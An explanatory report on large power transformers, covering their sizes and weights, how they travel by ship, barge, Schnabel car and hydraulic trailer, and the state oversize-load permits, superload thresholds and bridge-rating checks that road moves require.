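# Heavy-haul transport and oversize-load permits for large power transformers

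## What is a large power transformer, and why is it so hard to move?

A large power transformer changes the voltage of electricity on its way from power plants to customers, and can serve tens of thousands of homes. Once installed, it weighs from about a hundred tons to more than four hundred, and most of that weight has to be moved as a single piece. Moving it takes special rail cars and many-axle trailers, and on public roads it also takes permits, route checks and escorts. Much of this work creates records, and the load is easy to see. Because utilities put these transformers at power plants and high-voltage substations, one on the road may show where a new substation is being built, and some new substations serve data centers. How much a move can reveal depends first on the transformer's purpose, its weight and the number of pieces it travels in.

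The usual American definition comes from the U.S. Department of Energy's *Large Power Transformers and the U.S. Electric Grid* (2014), which counts any power transformer with a maximum rating of 100 megavolt-amperes (MVA) or more. A transformer's MVA rating is roughly the number of megawatts it can carry. GAO's *Electricity Grid* (2023), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, adopts the same threshold. In a 2011 trade case over Korean imports, the US International Trade Commission started at 60 MVA, so its count of large transformers includes units that the Department of Energy's definition leaves out. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the grid's reliability standards, used 100 MVA for transmission transformers but 75 MVA for generator step-up transformers, the units at power plants that raise the generator's voltage to that of the transmission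 line. The manufacturer ABB calls transformers large only if they are above 200 MVA or 275 kilovolts (kV).

### What transformers and substations do

Inside the transformer, copper coils called windings surround a core of special steel. Alternating current in one winding magnetizes the core first one way and then the other, and this changing magnetism produces a voltage in the second winding. The ratio of the two voltages is the same as the ratio of turns in the two windings. If one winding has two and a half times as many turns as the other, the transformer can convert 138 kV to 345 kV, or the reverse.

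Grids transmit power at high voltage to reduce the energy lost as heat in the lines. For the same power, ten times the voltage means a tenth of the current, and because heat loss grows with the square of the current, a hundredth of the loss. Power plants generate at 5 to 34.5 kV, according to GAO. Transformers step this up to between 230 and 765 kV for long-distance lines, and other transformers step it back down to between 15 and 34.5 kV for local distribution.

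Most of these voltage changes happen at substations. A high-voltage substation is a fenced site where transformers and switches connect transmission lines to generators, local grids or large customers. It also has circuit breakers, which cut off a faulty line, and sensors that let the utility monitor the equipment. ABB's *Novel Concept for Flexible and Resilient Large Power Transformers* (2018), a study for the Department of Energy, distinguishes generator step-up transformers from network transformers, which join two transmission systems with different voltages, and from step-down transformers, which feed the lower-voltage grid. Only some of these transformers are involved in serving a new customer.

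Current is also the reason a very large customer often needs its own substation. A data center that draws 300 megawatts would need about 5,000 amperes at 34.5 kV, the top of the distribution range. An ordinary distribution circuit carries a few hundred amperes, so the utility would have to run roughly ten circuits to the site, and the local substation would still have to supply all 300 megawatts. At 345 kV the same load draws about 500 amperes, which one transmission line can carry. The utility therefore usually brings a transmission line to the site, or close to it, and steps the voltage down there.

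A single transformer of 300 MVA or a little more could carry the data center's load, but designers tend to spread the load over several because the failure of a lone unit would black out the whole site. *Electric Grid Resiliency* (Bose, 2018), a set of slides from the New York utility Con Edison, describes a mobile substitute for a lost 450-megawatt distribution substation. It uses 100 MVA transformers that step 138 kV down to 13.8, 27 or 33 kV, so supplying 450 megawatts takes at least five. A designer who chose 90 MVA units would need the same number, and none of them would count as a large power transformer.

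### Where the weight comes from

Nearly all of a large power transformer's weight comes from its steel core, copper windings, steel tank, and the oil that fills the tank to insulate and cool the windings. The core consists of thin sheets of silicon steel. A transformer of 300 to 500 MVA needs 170,000 to 220,000 pounds of this steel (85 to 110 tons, or 77 to 100 tonnes), according to an industry estimate reported by the U.S. Department of Energy. Railroads normally carry loads of up to about 100 tons, so the core steel alone can reach that limit.

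Other parts sit outside the tank. Bushings are tall insulated posts that bring the line's conductors through the tank wall. Radiators and fans cool the oil, and a small raised tank called the conservator gives the oil room to expand. These parts add proportionally more to the transformer's height and width than to its weight.

The department took its table of typical sizes from a 2011 NERC report. The table ranges from a step-up transformer below the department's own 100 MVA threshold to a 410-ton transformer for the highest voltage used in the United States.

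| Use and type | Voltages (kV) | Capacity (MVA) | Weight, tons (tonnes) | Height, feet (meters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator step-up, three-phase | 115 / 13.8 | 75 | 110 (100) | 20 (6.1) |
| Generator step-up, three-phase | 345 / 13.8 | 300 | 185 (168) | 27 (8.2) |
| Generator step-up, single-phase | 345 / 22 | 300 | 225 (204) | 30 (9.1) |
| Generator step-up, single-phase | 765 / 26 | 500 | 325 (295) | 40 (12.2) |
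| Transmission, three-phase | 230 / 115 | 300 | 170 (154) | 25 (7.6) |
| Transmission, three-phase | 345 / 138 | 500 | 335 (304) | 30 (9.1) |
| Transmission, three-phase | 765 / 138 | 750 | 410 (372) | 45 (13.7) |
| Transmission, single-phase | 765 / 345 | 500 | 235 (213) | 40 (12.2) |

A transformer's weight rises only loosely with its capacity and voltage. Three of the machines have a capacity of 300 MVA, but they weigh 170, 185 and 225 tons. The heaviest of the three, a power-plant unit, is only ten tons lighter than a 500 MVA transmission unit. Weight alone therefore gives only a rough estimate of capacity and very little indication of purpose. Custom building makes the estimate even rougher, because utilities order these machines to their own specifications. An industry source told the department that factories build on average about 1.3 transformers to each design.

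### Installed weight and shipping weight

These figures almost certainly describe the installed transformer, since the 410-ton unit measures 56 feet by 40 and stands 45 feet high, too large to travel by road or rail in one piece. The department did not specify whether the weights include the oil. Before transport, workers drain the oil and remove the radiators, the bushings and the surge arresters, which protect against lightning. This leaves the tank with the core and windings inside. Its weight is the shipping weight, which is the figure that matters to a railroad or a bridge engineer.

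A sales listing by the equipment dealer TDI Group gives the complete and shipping weights of a 90 MVA transformer that Ferranti-Packard built for an electric arc furnace in a steelworks. The complete transformer weighs 257,971 pounds, or 129 tons (117 tonnes). The core and windings make up 62 percent of this, the oil 21 percent, and the tank and fittings 17 percent. The shipping weight without oil is 193,333 pounds, or 97 tons (88 tonnes). Draining the oil removes about 27 tons, and the rest of the reduction, a little under five tons, presumably comes from fittings that travel separately.

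The furnace transformer therefore travels at three-quarters of its installed weight. At that ratio, the 410-ton unit in the table would still weigh more than 300 tons in transit. The ratio is only a rough guide, though. The furnace transformer is just under 100 MVA, and it runs at low voltage and is water-cooled, so it lacks the tall bushings and big radiators of a transmission unit, which probably sheds a larger share of its weight. But stripping can only help so much for either type. Once the oil is drained, the core and windings make up more than four-fifths of the furnace transformer's weight.

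Some transformers travel with their insulating fluid inside. Siemens built emergency units for Con Edison that ship this way to save time on arrival, and it gives their transport weight as 216,000 pounds with the fluid. Bose lists the same units at 98 tons, which agrees with the Siemens figure if Bose means metric tonnes, since 98 tonnes is 216,000 pounds, or 108 American tons. Anyone who compares weights from different documents needs to know which ton the writer used and whether the weight includes the oil.

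### Why the core and windings travel as one piece

Manufacturers normally assemble a transformer's core and windings before shipping, although the parts would be easier to move separately, because the work requires clean, dry conditions. According to the U.S. Department of Energy, workers stack the core, make the windings and assemble the two, then dry the assembly because moisture weakens the insulation. The tank has to be ready before the drying ends, or the core and windings start to absorb moisture again. Final assembly needs a clean room, since even a little dust or damp can impair the transformer. The factory then tests it to confirm the voltage ratios, power rating and electrical impedance.

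Taking the block apart for transport would undo the drying and invalidate the test results. Crews would have to reassemble, dry and test it again on a building site, without the factory's heavy cranes, drying equipment and test bay. In its 2018 study, ABB considered a design in which the core and windings of each phase travel without the tank. This lowers the transport weight but requires assembly on site, and ABB judged that replacing such parts in the field would be feasible but not practical.

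A finished transformer is also delicate despite its weight. Railroads often sort freight cars by letting them roll down a slope and bump into the cars ahead. Those impacts can damage a transformer, so it needs special handling even where the track can bear the load.

### One three-phase unit or three single-phase units

The one accepted way to divide a transformer is to build a separate unit for each of the grid's three phases, and the designer has to choose this before the factory starts work. The phases are alternating currents that rise and fall one after another, so that the power they deliver together stays constant. A three-phase transformer handles all three in one tank, whereas single-phase units are installed three side by side by the utility. Most power transformers are three-phase, according to a notice about the Con Edison units on the German science news service idw.

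Conventional three-phase transformers are the norm because they cost less. In ABB's comparison, they were the cheapest option and took up the least ground. Designs with separate tanks for each phase need more core steel, oil and accessories, and weigh more in total on site. But each unit is lighter, and if one phase fails, the utility can replace that unit alone instead of the whole transformer.

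The slides on the Con Edison units give 300 MVA for the conversion from 345 to 138 kV and 108 tons for each phase's tank, so a set of three weighs about 324 tons. The three-phase machine in the Department of Energy's table weighs slightly more, at 335 tons, but has a capacity of 500 MVA at the same voltages. Con Edison accepted the extra weight for the capacity because it wanted to restore service in three days instead of three weeks, with pieces that fit on a truck or in a military cargo plane.

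The US Department of Homeland Security had made a similar choice for its Recovery Transformer, a prototype emergency replacement made up of three single-phase units of 200 MVA each. T&D World's *Recovery Transformer Program Produces EHV Replacement Prototype* identifies weight and size as the main problem its designers faced. T&D World's *Ready to Roll* describes a March 2012 drill that set out to move three units of this rating 900 miles from an ABB plant in St. Louis and energize them within a week. The crew still began by draining the oil to reduce the weight. The prototype's lighter design also shortens its life, which ABB expects to be five to ten years, compared with its 40-year target for a permanent replacement.

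Capacity is another reason to divide a transformer into single-phase units. Prolec GE's *Autotransformers* (2024) lists three-phase units up to 1,000 MVA and single-phase units up to 500 MVA, and Siemens Energy builds power transformers up to 1,300 MVA. Three 500 MVA single-phase units can together handle 1,500 MVA, more than any of these three-phase models. The largest stations on the 765 kV network may therefore have to use single-phase units, each of which can still weigh well over 200 tons.

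In a design study, ABB proposed splitting each phase further, usually into three modules. Each module would weigh less than 42 tonnes (46 tons), ABB's figure for what a semi-trailer truck could carry under state highway limits. A complete transformer of 100 to 600 MVA would arrive in nine or more truckloads. The purchase price would be higher, and ABB expected installation to make up roughly twice its usual share of the cost. ABB recommended building and testing one of these transformers.

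## How does a transformer get from the factory to its foundation?

In October 2013 a South Korean transformer reached a new substation in central Ohio, owned by the utility AEP Ohio, after traveling by sea, river, rail and road. It weighed 525,800 pounds (238 tonnes) and was the heaviest of five bound for the site. *WD-40 Among Tools Used by Edwards Crew to Move Massive Transformer* (Berg, 2013), an article in the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking, describes the trip. Many transformers skip one or more legs of this journey, but the Ohio moves used most of the common equipment.

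### From the factory to an inland port

After workers drain and strip a transformer for shipping, they usually fill the tank with dry air or nitrogen to keep moisture out. The removed parts travel separately as ordinary freight.

American buyers often get their transformers from factories abroad. According to the U.S. Department of Energy, the country's six power transformer plants met only about 15 percent of its demand for units of 60 MVA or more in 2010. Four new or expanded plants, including Hyundai's in Alabama, began production between 2010 and 2013, yet the heaviest Ohio transformer still came from Hyundai in South Korea. The other four Ohio transformers came by rail from a factory near Montreal.

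The Korean transformer crossed the Pacific and passed through the Panama Canal to the Gulf of Mexico, a trip of roughly 9,500 nautical miles that takes about four weeks at a cargo ship's typical 14 knots (16 miles an hour). A barge then took it from New Orleans up the Mississippi and Ohio rivers. Towboats push barges upstream at about five miles an hour, so a river leg of this length can take more than a week.

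Large transformers are easiest to move by water, and a site near a navigable river may not need rail transport. KHL's *Edwards hauls transformer from Belgium to backroads of Ohio* (2023) describes a 281-ton (255-tonne) replacement for a failed unit at a power plant in southern Ohio. The ocean and river legs were fairly simple, but the road move from the barge landing to the plant was difficult.

### Depressed-center flatcars and Schnabel cars

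At a port on the Ohio River, crews transferred the Korean transformer to a rail car with 12 axles, three times as many as an ordinary freight car. A loaded standard car puts about 35 tons on each axle, according to The Engines of Our Ingenuity, a University of Houston radio series. The 12-axle car weighed 145 tons empty and 408 tons (371 tonnes) with the transformer aboard, or 34 tons per axle. The load was more than two and a half times the normal maximum, but the extra axles kept the weight on each one at a normal level for the track.

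Railroads usually call Berg's "drop-deck car" a depressed-center flatcar. Its deck dips between the wheels at either end, so a tall load rides lower. Workers fasten the transformer to the deck, and the car's frame bears the weight and takes the pull of the train. Almost any transformer can travel this way if it fits the route, but the deck still adds two or three feet to the height of the load.

A Schnabel car carries the transformer between its two halves instead of on a deck. Each half has a long, tapering arm that rests on a group of axles. *Schnabel* is German for beak, and the car is named for the shape of these arms. The crew pins the bottom of each arm to the lower part of the tank. Higher up, the arm presses against the tank wall, so the weight of the load pushes the arm and tank together. Once the crew has raised the arms, the transformer hangs between them and forms the middle of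 the car. For the trip back, the crew joins the two arms to each other.

With nothing underneath it, the transformer can ride just above the rails. Some Schnabel cars also have hydraulics that lift the load or shift it sideways to get past an obstruction at very low speed. The largest Schnabel car in North America can move its load 44 inches up or down and 40 inches to either side. It is limited to 15 miles an hour when loaded and needs six operators in addition to the train crew.

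The drawback is that the tank has to act as part of a railroad car. The manufacturer must design it from the start to carry its own weight like a beam and withstand the pushing and pulling of the train. If a load cannot take those forces, the car's operators can fit a bridge between the arms and set the load on it. Trains' *Schnabel car* describes a generator shipped this way from a power plant in Centralia, Washington, in 2023. The article puts the capacity of such a car at 392 to 523 tons (356 to 474 tonnes), depending on how the operators set it up.

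### Thirty cars or three?

The U.S. Department of Energy reported in 2014 that North America had only about 30 Schnabel cars, and that renting one cost up to $2,500 a day. In 2024 the department put the number of specialized cars at about three. The two figures probably count different things, so they are not good evidence of a tenfold drop.

The figure of 30 was already circulating in 2012, alongside 31 for Europe and 25 for Asia, and it seems to cover Schnabel cars of every size. Far fewer could carry the heaviest loads. In *Schnabel cars in service in the USA (North America)*, on a model railroad forum, the user pro hobby posted a list from the car builder Kasgro of the ten active cars with 20 axles or more. Eight were due to leave service between 2017 and 2023 because of their age, and the status of a ninth was unknown. The tenth, with 36 axles, was due to run until 2053.

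If the owners kept to those dates, one or two of the ten cars were left by 2024, which is close to the department's three. Owners can apply to keep an old car running, which may explain the difference. The 2014 figure therefore probably counts all Schnabel cars, and the 2024 figure only the very large ones still in use. This inference is based on a forum post and planned retirement dates, so it could be wrong in detail.

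Neither figure can include depressed-center flatcars, which carry many of the transformers. Kasgro Rail (2025) lists 142 of them in its fleet, including 26 with 12 axles, nine with 16 and five with 20. Kasgro has described its 16-axle flatcars as 450-ton cars. That is more than the installed weight of the heaviest transformer in the Department of Energy's table, although such a unit might still be too tall to ride on a deck. A shortage of large Schnabel cars therefore delays the biggest and most awkward transformers, while a 263-ton unit like the one in Ohio can travel without a Schnabel car.

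Replacing the retired cars would be slow. When Kasgro finished its 36-axle Schnabel car in 2012, its chief executive said the company's largest Schnabel cars normally have 20 or 22 axles. The 36-axle car, which Westinghouse ordered for nuclear reactor parts, weighs 400 tons empty and can carry more than 1,000 tons (907 tonnes), according to Vantuono in *Kasgro builds “World’s Largest Railroad Car”*. Kasgro's 2025 list has one 36-axle Schnabel car and shows a 24-axle model only as a future build. In 2026, a transport company in Sweden ordered one 32-axle car for transformers and similar loads, and it expects delivery in August 2028, according to *Kiruna Wagon to build 490 t payload wagon for Sweden* (Savenkova and Stolchnev, 2026).

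### Rail clearance

Before a railroad accepts a load like this, its engineers check that the load can pass every bridge, tunnel and curve on the route. The shipper applies to the railroad where the trip begins or, if that is a small local line, to the first long-distance railroad. According to HLI (2016), a presentation for shippers, the application must include the proposed date, the origin and destination, the shipper and receiver, the type of car, and the load's shape, dimensions and weight. Most railroads charge $500 to $1,500 for the clearance form and do not reply until the shipper has paid. Most also review separately whether they have the resources to run the train.

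The load's shape matters as much as its greatest width, because a tunnel or bridge may have room for a wide load at one height but not at another. Curves make the fit tighter, since the middle of a long railcar swings toward the inside of the bend and its ends swing outward.

The Engines of Our Ingenuity points out that a bridge used by mile-long coal trains might fail under one very heavy car. Only a few coal cars are on a span at any moment, and their axles are spread out. The 12-axle car in Ohio put a normal load on each axle, but its axles were closer together, so each foot of the bridge carried more weight.

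Railroads often place idler cars, which are empty or lightly loaded, on either side of the transformer so that locomotives and other heavy cars don't add their weight to the same bridge span. According to a presentation to the Railroad Industrial Clearance Association, a trade body for oversize rail freight, 60 to 70 percent of large power transformers now need idlers because of old infrastructure. Few factories have room for more than four to six idlers along with the loaded cars.

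Rail clearance can take nine months, the Department of Energy reported in 2024. A route may cross several railroads, and a single weak bridge can force the shipper to look for another route or railcar. Even after clearance, the railroads don't commit to pickup, transit or delivery times. The destination therefore has to be specified long before the load moves, though the arrival date may remain uncertain until late in the trip.

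### Protection from shocks

The core and windings can weigh well over a hundred tons, and only clamps and braces hold them in place inside the tank. A hard jolt can shift a winding or loosen a clamp without leaving a mark on the outside. The damage may show up months later as an electrical fault, when the cause is difficult to prove. Figures on how many failures begin this way are hard to find.

For this reason, railroads keep transformers out of their sorting yards, and the one from Korea traveled on its own train. Manufacturers also commonly attach recorders that log every shock along the way. When the transformer arrives, engineers read the recorders and repeat some of the factory's electrical tests before they accept it.

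### From rail car to road trailer

The railroad rarely runs all the way to the site. In Ohio, the train stopped at a siding beside an existing AEP substation in Lewis Center, north of Columbus. There, a crew from Edwards Moving & Rigging, a Kentucky heavy-haul company, used a jack-and-slide system to move the transformer onto a road transporter. Danny Cain, the company's safety and risk manager, called the system "a mini railroad."

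The crew first jacked up the rail car to take the weight off its springs, which might otherwise have rebounded and upset the load as it moved away. Next they jacked up the transformer and used forklifts to lay steel rails beneath it. The rails led across to the transporter, with steel pedestals supporting them at several points. The transformer rested on Teflon-faced shoes, and the crew sprayed the rails with WD-40 to lubricate them.

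Hydraulic rams then pushed the transformer a couple of feet at a time. After each push, the crew moved the base of the rams forward to the next set of notches in the rails. This method is slow, but the load never hangs from a crane and stays close to its supports, so the risk of dropping it is much lower.

A crew in Wyoming used the same method in 2024 to move seven transformers of 335 tons (304 tonnes) each. *Moving 335-Ton Electrical Transformers on Public Roads Is a Big Job* (Gilboy, 2024) reports that the crew slid each transformer off its rail car and onto the ground, where the two halves of a trailer closed around it. The seven trips, of almost 80 miles each, took from May to mid-September.

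### Platform trailers and girder frames

The Ohio transporter was a hydraulic platform trailer, a low deck on many rows of small wheels. Crews build these trailers to suit the load by linking modules end to end and side by side. A hydraulic cylinder supports the deck above each set of wheels, and pipes connect the cylinders in groups. If one wheel hits a bump, oil flows from its cylinder to others in the group, so all the wheels in the group keep pressing on the road with about the same force. A stiff frame would put much of the load on whichever wheel stood highest.

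The transporter's wheels also steer. *Count the Wheels Under This Heavy-Haul Trailer!* (Berg, 2013) is an eyewitness account of the first of the Ohio transformers passing through the village of Sunbury that August. At a T intersection, the front nine rows of wheels turned one way and the back nine the other, but the transporter still needed two slow swings across a filling station's lot to get around. One man drove it on foot with a remote control, while spotters told him by radio how close the far end was to poles and wires.

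This transporter had 336 wheels and two 700-horsepower engines that drove hydraulic motors at the wheels. Some of the tires slipped on a modest hill in Sunbury, and two large forklifts had to help it up. For the heavier Korean transformer, Edwards used one engine unit, powered only 48 of the wheels, and brought a heavy truck tractor to help on the slopes.

The U.S. Department of Energy describes a smaller platform trailer, 70 feet long with 192 wheels, that still took up two lanes of traffic. The department calls this type "the Goldhofer," which is the name of a German manufacturer, but other companies build platform trailers too.

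A girder frame is roughly a Schnabel car for the road. The load hangs between two long beams, and a many-wheeled trailer carries each end of the frame. The transformer rides lower than it would on a deck, which helps it pass under bridges and wires. Its weight reaches the road at two places far apart, so a short bridge may have to carry only one trailer at a time. KHL's *Goldhofer combo helps Edwards move power components* describes a girder frame in Florida that was almost as long as a football field. It had 72 rows of axles, 576 tires and four truck tractors, and Edwards could obtain permits for loads of 350 to nearly 450 tons (318 to 408 tonnes).

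Such a long vehicle is hard to maneuver in a tight space. The Wyoming trailer was the same type, and near the destination the crew moved each transformer to a platform trailer for the last quarter-mile.

These loads move slowly on the open road. A transformer bound for Yuma traveled at 10 miles an hour, according to the Arizona Department of Transportation's *520-ton oversize load slowly makes its way through state* (2014). It entered Arizona from New Mexico on March 18, 2014, and was still on its way nine days later.

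The Ohio trips were much shorter. Berg gives 21 miles for the first and 17 for the Korean unit. Both took place on a Sunday because the state did not want them in heavier traffic. Engineers still spent 14 months on the plan, mapping every water main and railroad crossing on the way and the ramps that would keep the transporter from scraping the ground. Eight crews took part in the first trip, including police, tree trimmers and utility workers who took down wires and put them back up.

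### How much weight is on each axle?

The first Ohio transformer weighed 472,000 pounds and the transporter about 353,000, for a gross weight of 825,000 pounds, or 412 tons (374 tonnes). The transporter had 84 axles with four wheels each, so the load averaged about 9,820 pounds per axle.

An ordinary American truck may weigh up to 80,000 pounds, and federal law allows 34,000 pounds on a pair of axles, or 17,000 on each. The transporter weighed ten times as much as a fully loaded truck but put less than 60 percent as much weight on each axle. The job foreman told Berg that the tires lost their grip because the load on each wheel was too light.

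The comparison somewhat favors the transporter, because its axles were short and sat four abreast. Each of the 21 rows of axles carried about 39,300 pounds, more than twice the load on a truck axle. But a row was 21 feet wide, compared with 8.5 feet for a truck. The transporter therefore loaded the pavement much like a heavy truck, with each row carrying about 1,900 pounds per foot of road width, compared with 2,000 for a truck axle.

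Despite its low axle weights, the transporter loaded a bridge much more heavily than an ordinary truck does. It was 123 feet long and put about 6,700 pounds on each foot of its length, while a loaded 70-foot truck puts down about 1,100. The transporter filled both lanes, but even two trucks side by side would put only a third as much weight on each foot. A hauler with low axle weights therefore still needs the bridge checks that go with a road permit.

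Dividing the gross weight by the number of trailer axles can overstate the load on each axle. For the Wyoming move, Gilboy reports a gross weight of more than 1.5 million pounds and a trailer with 28 axles, which works out to about 54,000 pounds per axle. That figure is too high because the gross weight includes the extra trucks that helped on steep grades, which had their own axles.

Gross weight is also a poor guide to the transformer's weight. The transformer made up 57 percent of the total in the first Ohio move, but less than 45 percent in Wyoming with all the trucks attached. The 520 tons (472 tonnes) reported in Arizona almost certainly included the trailer and trucks, in which case the transformer could have weighed anywhere from about 230 to 300 tons (210 to 270 tonnes).

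### Onto the foundation and into service

At the new substation in Ohio, the crew used the jack-and-slide system again, sliding the transformer off the transporter and lowering it on jacks. The riggers had nearly finished by then, but the transformer was still only a sealed tank.

Electrical crews, often with specialists from the manufacturer, then refit the radiators, fans, conservator and bushings that the factory had removed. To keep moisture out, they watch the weather and limit how long the tank stays open. Next they pump out the air to draw moisture from the insulation, and fill the tank with filtered, dried oil. The furnace transformer described earlier holds about 27 tons (24 tonnes) of oil, more than an ordinary tanker truck can usually carry in one trip, and a big transmission unit needs several truckloads. The oil has to stand, commonly for a day or more, so that trapped gas can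 escape. Finally the crew tests the transformer, compares the results with the factory's, and connects it to the grid.

The best-known timings for this work, such as Con Edison's three-day target and the week allowed in the 2012 drill, come from emergency planning, where each day of delay matters. A new substation has no failed transformer to replace and cannot operate until its lines, switches and controls are also ready, so its transformers may stand on their foundations for months before they carry power.

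## What permits does a road move need, and what do they record?

A trailer carrying a large power transformer exceeds every ordinary weight limit, so the hauler needs permission from the owner of each road on the route. No national office in the United States issues a permit for the whole trip, and a hauler may need one from each of several states, counties and cities. These permits record the vehicle and its route exactly, but describe the cargo and its recipient much more vaguely.

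### Why there is no national permit

Federal law limits truck weights on the Interstate highways, but the states own those highways and enforce the limits. A state that let ordinary trucks exceed them would risk losing federal road money. The Kentucky Legislature, for example, has barred the state from setting limits that exceed federal law or endanger its federal highway aid. Federal rules exempt loads that cannot reasonably be divided, and let each state decide when to permit them and on what conditions.

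Another reason is practical. Whether a bridge can carry a 400-ton vehicle depends on its design and present condition, and the bridge's owner keeps records of both.

A state permit covers only the state's own roads. The Illinois Department of Transportation's *Oversize and Overweight Permit Movements on State Highways* (2025), a booklet that prints the state's rules in proposed form, requires separate permits for local roads and for the Illinois Tollway. In Chicago, a hauler needs both state and city permits on state highways other than expressways.

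One load that traveled from Houston to the Canadian border required 13 permits: seven from states, five from counties and one from a city. The cargo weighed only 105,000 pounds, or 53 tons (48 tonnes), about half as much as one of Con Edison's emergency transformers. The hauler also notified 49 utilities and local authorities, and needed help from utilities 12 times. Weak bridges and low overpasses made the trip about 450 miles longer than the direct route of 1,920 miles. The load entered Nebraska for one mile to get around an overpass in Wyoming.

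### The 80,000-pound limit and the bridge formula

On the Interstates, federal law limits a single axle to 20,000 pounds, in addition to the limits of 80,000 for a whole truck and 34,000 for a pair of close axles, called a tandem. A truck can meet all three limits and still be illegal if it is too short, because a short truck concentrates its weight on one part of a bridge. The federal bridge formula prevents this by tying weight to length:

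W = 500 × [ L × N ÷ (N − 1) + 12 × N + 36 ]

W is the greatest weight in pounds, to the nearest 500, that any group of two or more consecutive axles may carry. L is the distance in feet between the first and last axles of the group, and N is the number of axles in it.

For a common five-axle truck with 51 feet between its first and last axles, L × N ÷ (N − 1) is 51 × 5 ÷ 4, or 63.75. Adding 60 and 36 gives 159.75, and multiplying by 500 gives 79,875, which rounds to 80,000 pounds. With only 40 feet between those axles, the truck would be allowed 73,000 pounds. Titan Worldwide's *Indiana Axle Weight Limits*, a freight company's guide, notes one exception. Two consecutive tandems may carry 34,000 pounds each if their outer axles are at least 36 feet apart, although the formula alone would allow the four axles only 66,000 pounds together.

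The 825,000-pound Ohio transporter had 21 rows of axles over 123 feet, but the formula would have allowed it only about 208,500 pounds, even without the 80,000-pound cap. Adding axles therefore cannot make such a vehicle legal without a permit, although it makes the permit easier to get.

To get a permit, the hauler must show that the load cannot sensibly travel in smaller pieces. In Illinois, a load meets this test if taking it apart would make it unusable for its purpose, destroy its value or take more than eight hours. A transformer's core and windings should easily meet this test. Illinois also allows only a single object on an overweight vehicle, so the radiators and bushings must travel on separate trucks.

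### When does a load become a superload?

States issue most overweight permits by formula or by computer. A load above a certain weight or size is a superload, which the state reviews individually. The thresholds differ widely.

| State | Gross weight, pounds | In tons (tonnes) | Other triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky | Over 200,000 | 100 (91) | None listed |
| Illinois | No single figure; the routine maximum is 120,000 for a tractor-trailer with six or more axles | 60 (54) | Wider than 14 feet 6 inches |
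| Indiana | Over 200,000 | 100 (91) | Higher than 15 feet, wider than 17 feet or longer than 110 feet |
| North Carolina | Over 132,000 | 66 (60) | 17 feet wide or more |
| Texas | Over 254,300, or over 200,000 with less than 95 feet between the outer axles | 127 (115), or 100 (91) | Any axle or axle group above the permit maximum |

The Indiana figures come from the Indiana Department of Revenue's *Oversize/Overweight Vehicle Permit Fees* (2026), and the North Carolina figures come from NCDOT, the state's transportation department. The Texas thresholds come from TxDMV, the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues the state's permits. The Kentucky weight figure comes from OpenEI, an energy information website that cites the state's own summary.

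Official documents from the same state do not always agree. Indiana's *Superload Escorts* puts the weight threshold at 108,000 pounds. Under North Carolina's *19A N.C. Admin. Code 2D.0601*, a load needs a superload permit at a width of 15 feet.

These differences hardly matter for a large power transformer, which exceeds all the weight thresholds once it is on a trailer. The 90 MVA furnace transformer described earlier has a shipping weight of 193,333 pounds. The vehicle on the Houston trip weighed 113,000 pounds empty, so a similar vehicle carrying the furnace transformer would weigh more than 300,000 pounds.

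The thresholds affect how many other loads fall into the same class as transformers. *Advances in State DOT Superload Permit Processes and Practices* (Farrar, Becker, Braden and colleagues, 2014) lists transformers among the typical superloads, along with concrete girders, presses for car factories and wind turbine parts. In *Raw Survey Results*, a 2014 survey of permit offices, Pennsylvania reported about 1,500 superheavy permits a year with a weight threshold of 201,000 pounds. Arkansas reported 3,000 with a threshold of 180,000 pounds, and West Virginia reported 35,000 with a threshold of 120,000 pounds. West Virginia's office may have counted more than the loads it reviews individually. Even so, in any of these states, superload status is only weak evidence that a load is a transformer.

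### From load drawing to route

Once the hauler has a contract, it begins the permit application by choosing a trailer, drawing the loaded vehicle and calculating the weight on each axle. On a trip through several states, the trailer has to meet the strictest state's limits. According to *Maximum Permitted Axle Weights*, part of a national study of oversize trucking, the most a permit allowed on a single axle ranged from 20,000 to 29,000 pounds, and more than a dozen states decided case by case. Adding axles reduces the weight on each one but makes the vehicle longer and heavier, which can require more escorts and permits.

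For a superload, Kentucky requires side and rear drawings that show the axle spacings. In Illinois, an axle spacing that is off by 12 inches violates the permit, and the permit is void if the hauler cannot correct the spacing.

Next, the hauler states where the trip starts and ends. *Verification of Texas Superheavy Load Criteria for Bridges* (Bourland, Chang and Jao, 2011) reports that Texas at the time required the hauler to submit a map showing the starting and ending points in relation to a state highway, along with a copy of its contract to move the load. That is enough for a highway department, which mainly needs to know where the load will enter and leave its roads.

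States differ in who proposes the route. In Kentucky, applicants request specific roads. In Texas, the permit office drew up the route, consulted the highway districts along it and then sent it to the hauler, who inspected it for suitability.

A route survey is a more formal version of that inspection, in which someone drives the planned road and checks its height, width, turns, wires and bridges. Kentucky requires the hauler to submit a survey if the loaded vehicle is higher than 15 feet 6 inches. TxDMV requires a route inspection certificate above 18 feet 11 inches in height, 20 feet in width or 125 feet in length. The Ohio transporter's rows of axles were 21 feet wide, so it would have needed a certificate in Texas. Illinois sends its own district staff if the load is wider than 16 feet or higher than 17 feet, and charges $40 for each district.

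The survey may be weeks old by the time the load moves, so many states also require the lead escort vehicle to carry a height pole, usually set about six inches higher than the load. If the pole strikes a wire or a sign, the escort driver radios the truck to stop.

### How engineers check the bridges

In the Texas procedure that Bourland and colleagues describe, mapping software linked to the state's bridge inventory listed every bridge and culvert on the route. The permit office sent this list, the load drawings and the bridges' inspection reports to the hauler's engineering consultant, whom the state had to approve. Under the Texas Administrative Code's *Bridge Report*, a certified outside firm must still show in writing that the bridges and culverts can carry the load before the transportation department will release the route for a permit.

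The engineers first sort the bridges. Many need only a simple check of bending strength, because the engineers know that bridges of that type, age and condition can take the load. Others need closer study, including bridges that curve, cross at an angle or have been strengthened by repairs. If the route includes a historic bridge or one with a posted weight limit, the engineers ask for a different route. *Superheavy Loads*, part of the Texas Department of Transportation's bridge manual, tells reviewers to read the full written inspection record of any bridge with a condition rating of 4 or less on a scale of 0 to 9.

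For each remaining bridge, the engineers compare the strength available with the strength the load would use up. Leaving out the safety factors, the calculation is:

rating factor = (strength of the girder − strength used by the bridge's own weight) ÷ strength used by the load

The load can cross if the result is 1 or more. For an occasional heavy load, engineers generally accept stresses of up to about 75 percent of the level at which the steel starts to deform permanently. The stress from ordinary trucks has to stay well below that limit because they cross every day.

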